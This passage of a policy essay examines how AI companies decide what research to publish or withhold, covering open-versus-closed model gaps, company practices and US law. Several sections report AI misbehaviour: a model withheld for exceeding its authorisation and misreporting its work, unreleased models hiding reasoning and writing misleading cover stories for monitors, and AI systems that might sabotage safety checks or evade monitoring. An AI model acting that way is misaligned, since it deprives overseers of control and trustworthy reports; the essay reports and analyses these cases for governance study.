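AI systems that do research break the assumption of a constant rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Completing twice as many short tasks doesn't mean making twice as many discoveries, but if similar agents did double every rival's rate, the four months would shrink to two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned of an avalanche of advances in pretraining as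 soon as 2027, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A board that used rediscovery times from 2023 to estimate a delay would probably overestimate it.

### What the gap between open and closed models measures

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI had earlier put the gap at three months.

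This matches the four months in the example only by coincidence, since the example's five teams and 20 months are invented. It is still some of the best evidence available on how long a lead lasts, and it suggests that a company should estimate in months how long secrecy will hold others back and be suspicious of any plan that depends on a lead of several years.

The four-month gap between open and closed models is only indirect evidence of how long other developers would take to reach a withheld result. Developers of open models can read published research, hire people from closed companies, and train on the answers of closed models, so a team without that help would presumably take longer. But they also have to train and release an entire model, which takes time and computing power even if they already have the idea, so a single technique might reach them much sooner.

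Epoch AI compares models by release date, which can be long after the company built them. Field and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. Epoch AI's measure of the gap between closed and open models also leaves out closed rivals. Another large company may have matched a result within weeks, even if no open model did for months.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on questions about assembling IKEA furniture. *how far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model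 from 3.4 months earlier but still trailed the best closed model, scoring 51 against 60 on the index used there.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding an advance could delay the average developer by four months, but a careless one by two months and a careful one by a year. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies a version of this problem for a company that has already built a powerful model and must decide whether to release the weights. The paper models attacks and defences, so it doesn't directly address whether a slower field is safer, but it shows why the average delay can mislead.

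Commey divides the people who might use the model into sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. If the company withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for a substitute. They might build one, steal one, imitate a hosted model, or download a competitor's. As in the formula above, each group finds one at a constant rate, independently of the other. Commey also assumes that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that the company keeps to the policy it announces.

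His main result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. In his illustrative figures, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, attackers have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50 percent chance. Immediate release would raise both groups' chance of access to 100 percent, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

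Attackers can get a capability before defenders do because a state or a large criminal group can break into a company or buy access through intermediaries. Most defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, can't or won't do this. But defenders can also be faster. If attackers would take five years on average without a release and defenders eight months, release adds 82 points for attackers and only 22 for defenders.

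Releasing a model may be the wrong choice even when withholding it would hinder defenders more than attackers. Opportunistic attackers have few ways to get a substitute, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of a release. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence, and a release cannot be undone.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations where it did best |
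|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards that users can remove | 44% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then open weights | 31% |
| Hosted or otherwise controlled access | 18% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 7% |

These aren't probabilities, and he didn't estimate the ranges from data. Controlled access did best in 8 percent of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32 percent when he widened them. So a board can't use the model to choose a policy, but can use it to decide what to find out, starting with how quickly each group could get a substitute.

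A board worried about acceleration could ask whom it would slow by withholding a training method. Large rivals with ample computing power may rediscover the method in months, while university safety researchers may never do so. Withholding it would then slow the researchers more than the rivals, the opposite of what the board wanted. The board could reduce this problem by giving the researchers access to a model trained with the method, without telling them how the method works.

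### Safety research that also raises capability

Some results make AI both safer and more powerful, as training on users' preferences did. Under its policy, MIRI has withheld safety research partly because it could also make AI more powerful.

MIRI was trying to make basic ideas about AI precise, such as what it means for a system to aim at a goal. It used two comparisons to explain why it couldn't tell whether the results would be safe to publish. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest possible error in a calculation. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so a safety result like that should be shared with everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to discover the methods that can. A safety result like that might lead to much more powerful systems, and it could take five or ten years for anyone to notice.

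MIRI concluded that it should release results slowly, perhaps very slowly. It acknowledged that the results would be useless unless they eventually reached the people building AI. The longer it waited, the less time others would have to build on the results, and the more likely somebody else would be to waste effort on the same problem.

Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good", at least if it didn't spill over too much into other forms of openness. His view is sound for most safety research, but it doesn't settle these cases, because the problem here is the spillover.

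A developer that expects very powerful AI within a few years has less reason to withhold abstract theory. MIRI noted that if existing methods were already close to producing powerful AI, a new theory would have little time to influence capability research, and most of its effect would come from its direct use in making systems safer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a technique that makes models more capable immediately.

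How much is lost by withholding a technique also depends on who withholds it. MIRI wasn't training large models, so a technique it kept secret protected nobody. A company can use a secret safety technique on its own models, but that won't prevent an accident at a competitor that doesn't have it. The company should publish a technique that fixes a serious problem in everyone's models, even if it also improves their performance by a few percent. But if a technique halves the cost of training and only slightly improves the results of a safety test, the board shouldn't approve it for publication just because it is called safety research.

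### Is restraint pointless if rivals publish?

Developers often argue that withholding a result achieves nothing because somebody else will publish it. This is nearly true when many teams are close. If ten rivals would each take five months on average, withholding the result delays the field by about two weeks, which may not be worth depriving anyone of it. With five rivals at 20 months, the delay is a modest four months, but delays can add up. If the company withholds three such results in a row, and rivals need each one before they can look for the next, the total delay is a year.

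The four-month estimate also depends on the first rival to find the result publishing it. If all five rivals keep it to themselves, the first still finds it after four months on average, but the second takes nine and the last takes almost 46. The average wait is then 20 months, so one company's restraint delays its rivals about five times as long, on average, if they follow the same policy.

Restraint is more likely to spread if developers are open about it, because other companies can't follow a policy they don't know about. Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Competitors can respond to public statements like this, but such statements are easy to make, so competitors have good reason to wait and see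 whether the company acts on them.

The stronger objection to withholding results is that it doesn't slow down the company that withholds them. A company that halves its training costs and tells nobody can still use the savings to build a more powerful model. Its rivals fall behind, but the world's most advanced system arrives just as soon. The larger lead makes the world safer only if the company uses some of it for safety work, as in Bostrom's example of the six-month safeguard. Before a board withholds a result to gain time, it should ask the company's leaders what they will do with that time, and whether they will delay their own next training run if the safety work isn't finished.

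## What do the leading AI companies publish and withhold?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot of safety research and long accounts of what their models can do, but they withhold most of what a rival would need to build the same models. DeepSeek publishes more of its methods, along with its models' weights. Companies rarely explain how they decide which papers to release. Most of what outsiders know comes from short policy statements, staff who talk to journalists, and the releases themselves.

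### Google DeepMind's embargo

After speaking to seven current and former researchers, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others.

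In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, which gave Google reason to regret its openness. One current researcher said they couldn't imagine the lab releasing such a paper now.

DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. An employee told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. If so, DeepMind has reasons for withholding research besides beating its rivals. A person close to DeepMind replied that the lab does not block papers on security flaws, and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its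 teams' ability to publish, which doesn't contradict the report of an embargo.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, feared that DeepMind's new rules would prevent releases as important as AlphaFold, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). But AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and the reported embargo covered generative AI, so it is more likely to delay an advance like the transformer.

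Six months is also longer than the four-month average lead that Epoch AI measured for closed models over open ones in 2026. By the time an embargo ends, the strongest rivals may have found something equivalent. That would leave mostly university researchers and small companies still waiting for the paper.

### What the other companies say

OpenAI came to publish less, as it had predicted in its charter. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, design, training data and training method out of the technical report. It gave both competition and safety as reasons, but readers couldn't tell how much each had mattered. In December 2025, *Wired* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had also become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do.

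In March 2023, Anthropic said that it generally doesn't publish capability research because it doesn't want to speed up the field, but that it does publish safety research. Bostrom examined the same argument for withholding research. Anthropic also sells its models, and the policy protects its trade secrets, so the company can follow it without having to choose between safety and profit.

Whether a company publishes safety techniques that its competitors would find useful is a better test of its openness. Anthropic published one in December 2022, Constitutional AI, which trains a model using another model's judgments in place of many human ones. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although the company had less to lose because it had not yet launched Claude to the public.

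Meta has released the weights of many of its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in 2024 that releasing weights didn't hurt Meta because selling access to models wasn't its business. In July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Both statements concern models more than research papers.

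DeepSeek published a paper with R1's weights in January 2025, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek did not release the training data. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead and that openness helps attract talented people. Both reasons concern competition, so companies can have commercial motives for publishing as well as for withholding.

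### Three reasons for the same silence

A company may withhold a paper because it fears harm, competition or embarrassment. Outsiders can't tell which from the paper's absence alone, but they could learn something about the reason from what the company withholds, when it eventually publishes it, and whom it tells before then.

| What to look at | If the company fears harm | If it fears competitors | If it fears embarrassment |
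|---|---|---|---|
| Results it withholds | Those that help attackers or speed up the field | Those that cut costs or improve products, however harmless | Unflattering ones, even if nobody could misuse or copy them |
| When it publishes | When a defence is ready | When the advantage has gone | When it has fixed the problem, or never |
| Whom it tells first | People who can prevent the harm, including rivals | Nobody outside | As few people as possible |

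By these tests, the reported DeepMind policy looks mostly commercial. A fixed six-month delay isn't tied to how long a defence takes to prepare. Reluctance to publish comparisons unfavourable to Gemini looks like fear of embarrassment, since it is hard to see how anyone could use them to do harm. The ChatGPT paper is harder to classify. DeepMind was practising coordinated disclosure if it told OpenAI about the vulnerabilities and waited for a fix, but if it told nobody, it was avoiding a quarrel and leaving ChatGPT's users exposed.

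The tests work badly for a method that makes training cheaper. Anything that speeds up the field also helps competitors, so a company worried about acceleration and a company worried about its market share would withhold the same papers. The best evidence is whether the company itself uses the savings to train a stronger model sooner, which a company that fears acceleration should hesitate to do.

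Internal records would settle many of these cases, particularly if reviewers wrote down their reasons before anyone outside asked. Without those records, it helps to look at how withholding affects the company's finances. Keeping a training method secret usually benefits the company, whereas keeping a finished model off the market loses it sales.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up the sales it could have made from the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its actions to users, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports.

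Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding "laziness". A model that gives up at the first obstacle will rarely exceed its authority, but it won't finish much work. A more persistent model gets more done but may try to work around a restriction as it would any other obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors.

The decision is better evidence of a safety motive than a policy statement would be, because OpenAI gave up a finished product and named the fault. But customers don't want a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work, so this model might also have sold badly or caused expensive accidents. OpenAI was also under scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so it had commercial and reputational reasons to hold the model back as well as safety reasons. It would be stronger evidence if a company withheld a model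 that customers liked because of a safety failure they would never have noticed.

A government order can also lead a company to withdraw a model. In June 2026, the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Sherwood News reports that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

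OpenAI has repeatedly published results from models it has not released. *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems that experts had set as a test. In May, OpenAI shared a model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and in August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

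An early version of Astra produced those ten results. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the computing needed to find them would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for Sol, a smaller model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote the proofs in a form a computer could check.

By September, OpenAI was announcing results faster than it published them. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, said that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but didn't identify the problems. Mathematicians complained that they couldn't check claims without proofs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

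OpenAI formed the advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and describes it as independent. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, and to avoid turning discoveries into marketing.

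OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts on 6 October. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which an unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company gave statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, so readers could see that it hadn't solved them all. It also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

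Some manuscripts had been checked much more thoroughly than others. For many proofs, OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. Mathematicians then mainly have to confirm that the Lean version states the problem they care about. Other proofs had no Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some might contain errors. It promised to post corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

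Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the advisory group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times says the group had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because the group was advising on how to release the work, and Engadget also says mathematicians still had to assess it.

OpenAI did not name the model or publish the prompts, although the group had asked companies to do both. The company told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. Outsiders can check the mathematics without knowing how the model produced it, but they can't check how much human help it had, which matters for judging how capable it is.

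In its announcement, OpenAI discussed citations, revisions and writing quality, but did not mention any review for misuse. Most pure mathematics carries little risk, but the release reportedly included improvements to key computer algorithms. A faster algorithm can sometimes weaken encryption or make a powerful model cheaper to train. A publication review should at least have flagged those papers for a specialist.

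Publishing so many results can also make other people more secretive. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in September that even a rumour about someone's project could set off a huge AI-powered effort to finish it first. Researchers might then stop sharing promising ideas, reversing a centuries-old tradition of openness.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November, OpenAI disclosed something closer to its business. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining. A model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

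log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower score means better predictions, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0. The middle column below converts each score into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. The other figures come from the Free Press Journal's account of the essay.

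| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could usefully reason in steps |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | "Transformative" abilities appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | After an upgrade, a model began solving long-standing mathematical problems |
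| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | OpenAI expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki says that OpenAI could not tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that the scores improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes the faster improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI systems automating the work.

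Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's comment, "More than Anthropic did!"

A company that gives away useful information for safety's sake deserves some credit, but OpenAI could also gain from the disclosure, since evidence of a lead impresses investors and recruits. OpenAI measured the scores on its own test data, so outsiders can't easily check them.

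Pachocki wanted the figures to support an agreement between developers. They would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set another limit.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that he listed four weaknesses of perplexity himself. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable. The most serious weakness is that letting a model reason in steps makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stop at the perplexity limit and keep building stronger systems.

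Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on pre-training perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development. They point out that a developer could game it, for instance by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". That model would predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit but would lose almost none of its usefulness. They would still accept a perplexity limit as part of a wider agreement.

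### Keeping a model inside the company

Two days after Pachocki's essay, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed these models could be made safe enough to release. Some wanted to restrict future models to internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

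Her sources said the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

Strong unreleased models almost certainly exist. OpenAI had just published mathematics produced by one model, and Mills says an Anthropic mathematician had used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems. It is harder to judge how badly the models behaved, because the sources were anonymous and she gives no test results. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

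OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

Withholding a model stops outsiders from misusing it through the company's service, but it doesn't stop a spy from stealing the weights or the model from doing damage while the company uses it internally. The company may also give it more sensitive work than any customer would. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could manipulate safety results, put exploitable flaws into code, or poison the training data of its successors.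 Employees could also misuse a powerful model that nobody outside the company knows about.

A company has more control over its own staff than over millions of customers. It can limit who uses an internal model, record everything the model does, and shut it down without breaking a contract. Whether internal use is safer than release depends largely on what the company lets the model access. A model that answers questions on an isolated network can do much less damage than one with permission to change the training code.

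When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders also lose the chance to find its faults. Ordinary users exposed the sycophancy of OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o by complaining within days of its release. If OpenAI had kept that version internal, its own staff would have had to notice the problem while the model was praising their ideas.

### What developers could disclose about internal use

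Charnock and colleagues suggest how a company could give outsiders some of this information without releasing the model. They focus on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, or maintaining the company's core systems. This includes models that customers can also use, because a model's public release reveals little about the access it has inside the company. They want developers to answer questions in four areas:

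- Capabilities: how the model relates to the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research and programming, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
- Usage: which tasks it does, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety measures: how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to get the model to fool the monitors.
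- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it plans to do if the model behaves worryingly.

AI companies already disclose some information about how they use their models internally. Anthropic reported that staff became about four times as productive with Mythos Preview and that they used the model widely during the later stages of its development. OpenAI said that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Neither statement includes how often a person checked the model's work.

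Disclosing more also carries risks. A detailed account of the monitoring could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade it. If a company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research, competitors might do the same to keep up. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. They also propose that developers report test scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

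Outside reviewers with private access can find faults that the company has missed. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could fix these without first publishing instructions for exploiting them.

Confidentiality helps much less when a company fears embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't remove the risk that a regulator will find the company's practices alarming. They argue that companies should still want to know about a problem before it causes a serious incident. That is true of the company as a whole, but the manager who decides what to disclose may have approved the practice.

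Companies also have less reason to disclose any of this if oversight begins only at release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an oversight scheme for advanced AI. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* quotes a critic who asked whether the scheme would exempt a company that never released its model and used it only to build more powerful ones.

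## Could anyone outside the company require or check a review?

Outsiders can influence what an AI company publishes, but nobody in the United States has a general power to make a company review its research before publishing it. Conferences can reject papers, funders can attach conditions to grants, and auditors can check whatever a company agrees to show them. The government can restrict a few kinds of information by law, but in 2026 it relied more on requests.

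### Journals and conferences

NeurIPS, which once required impact statements, now gives papers that raise ethical concerns a second round of review. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, ordinary reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them can flag a paper that may break the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper, and its authors can reply. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject one on ethical grounds in extreme cases, even if the science is good.

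Under the code, authors should put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as making users accept a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. The code doesn't list faster AI development among its concerns, so the cheaper training method in the invented case would probably not be flagged. The method might even count as a benefit under the environment heading, since it saves electricity. Authors should also give enough information for others to reproduce their results, which makes it harder to leave out a dangerous detail.

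NeurIPS's ethics review happens late. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled the main reviews for 6–20 July and emergency ones until 13 August. Authors may post their papers online at any time, so a flagged paper could already have been public for months, and rejecting it would not remove the copies. A company can also skip the conference, as OpenAI did when it posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts on its own site.

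NeurIPS says the process isn't meant as punishment. In the rare cases where it rejected papers on ethical grounds, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

A journal has more influence if the authors want its prestige and haven't posted anything yet. *Science* was able to publish the Twist and Microsoft study and have the sensitive data held in a restricted archive because the researchers had kept that data private.

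### Funders and auditors

Funders can act before there is anything to publish, as the US government now does for dangerous biology. A foundation or science agency could require applicants for AI grants to answer a screening question like RAND's. This would cover universities and non-profits but not the largest AI companies, which mostly pay for their own research. Those companies' investors could demand a review procedure, but they would usually profit from secrecy and so have little reason to check whether a company is withholding too much.

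An auditor could check a company's reviews without deciding what the company publishes. Useful checks would include rereading a random sample of projects whose leaders answered "no" to the screening question, and comparing the public log of withheld work with the full log. An auditor could also check whether reviewers recorded a safety reason for a restriction before the company started using the method commercially.

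So far, auditors have needed a company's invitation, as METR did when it tested Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside AI laboratories (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). A bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent audits of frontier systems (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Both proposals are mainly about models. Someone auditing publication decisions would have to read the company's unpublished research, which it may guard more closely than anything except its model weights.

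### What US law allows

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the government its strongest power over research. Information about how to design nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a government file. The Act would apply to an AI company whose researchers, or arguably whose model, produced a nuclear weapon design. It doesn't cover methods for building AI, and Congress would need to pass a new law to treat them the same way.

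The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only when someone applies for a patent. If a defence agency thinks disclosing the invention would harm national security, the government can order the inventor to keep it secret. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. In recent years, more than 5,000 have been in force at once. In 1978, George Davida, who later opposed voluntary review by the NSA, received an order covering an encryption device he had tried to patent. He protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. An order could also cover an AI training method, but a company can avoid the Act by keeping the method a trade secret or publishing it without seeking a patent.

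Export controls can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national in the United States. They generally don't cover unclassified information that is already public or the results of fundamental research that scientists are free to publish. There are exceptions, including for some encryption software. A company may therefore need a licence to send a method to one foreign colleague but not to publish it.

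The Commerce Department kept this distinction in a January 2025 rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted models with published weights. In May, the department announced that it was scrapping the rule. Export controls are more effective against a hosted model. The government used them in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and De Mooy writes that the resulting shutdown lasted nineteen days.

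If Congress wanted to go further, the First Amendment would be an obstacle. American courts presume that a "prior restraint", an order stopping publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had relied on interviews and public sources. The government dropped the case six months later because others had published similar information. No higher court decided whether the government could enforce the "born secret" rule against the magazine.

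A law requiring government approval for AI capability papers would be harder to defend than the order against *The Progressive*, because a cheaper training method is much further from causing deaths than a bomb design. Computer code may also have some protection as speech. In 1999, two of three judges on an appeal panel held that encryption code was speech and that the government's licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. Whether model weights are protected is less clear, since nobody reads them to learn the ideas inside.

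People can give up some of this protection by agreement. In 1980, the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without submitting it for review, as he had promised to do. AI researchers who accept security clearances make similar promises, so government contracts may give officials more control over papers than any of these statutes does.

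### Review by request

The US government's review of new models is officially voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the NSA to design a framework for testing models up to thirty days before release. By mid-October, the government hadn't published the framework. Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that the framework exempts open-source models, which a developer can't recall after a mistake.

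Accounts differ on how voluntary this arrangement is. A White House official told CNBC that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Both accounts could be accurate if companies comply because refusing would leave them worse off, which De Mooy thinks likely.

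The government has also asked companies to hold back research. While testing unreleased models in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government. VandeHei reports that the companies hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the administration asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. Sabah's *NSA'dan OpenAI ve Anthropic'e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), citing the *Financial Times* and others, describes a milder alternative in which the companies would limit the work to small teams.

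The companies seem to have accepted limits on publication but not the pause. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when" and would not publish their methods. They also argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) describes this as apparent confirmation that their tests were continuing.

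Keeping the methods secret is easier to justify here than for most AI research because defenders can protect themselves without knowing how the attacks work. On 2 December, the NSA warned that the discoveries affected some encryption now in use, and the government urged organisations to adopt newer standards, according to Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Those standards don't have the same weaknesses.

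Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes a more open release earlier in the year. The company found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and shared it with HAWK's designers in June. It gave the government and industry partners copies of its research before publishing it in full.

In December, by contrast, the public had to trust the companies and the NSA about how serious the weaknesses were. The NSA has the same conflict of interest it had in the 1970s, since part of its job is to break other people's codes.

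### A proposal for compulsory review

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Scher of MIRI, examines how governments could check compliance with an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would restrict research as well as AI chips, because better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips.

Scher deliberately leaves open which research to restrict. The draft agreement he uses as an example focuses on work likely to make the most advanced AI more capable, and might include AI chip design. It could also ban research that would help people evade inspectors, such as ways to train a model across many scattered computers. Researchers could continue work in a less restricted "controlled" category under monitoring.

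Companies and researchers doing controlled work would register their plans with an international authority and submit their results before publication. Officials would check that the work had stayed out of banned areas, perhaps using automated classifiers to save time. Researchers could no longer develop high-risk code in public repositories, as some do now.

In this kind of review, unlike a company's, the authority would be looking for signs that someone had broken the agreement. Anyone who had done so knowingly would be unlikely to submit the evidence, so the review would mostly catch mistakes and misunderstandings. Scher informally ranks pre-publication review eighth among twelve ways to monitor known AI organisations, with automated checks of code first. For finding secret projects, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective.

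He doesn't assess how well classifiers would work on papers, but he describes their weaknesses elsewhere. Users can disguise what they are asking a model to do, and an AI system that reviews code might be fooled, lack the skill, or even sabotage the check. False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose researchers submit 10,000 papers a year, of which 100 contain banned work. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag 585 papers, 495 of them wrongly, and miss 10 that contain banned work.

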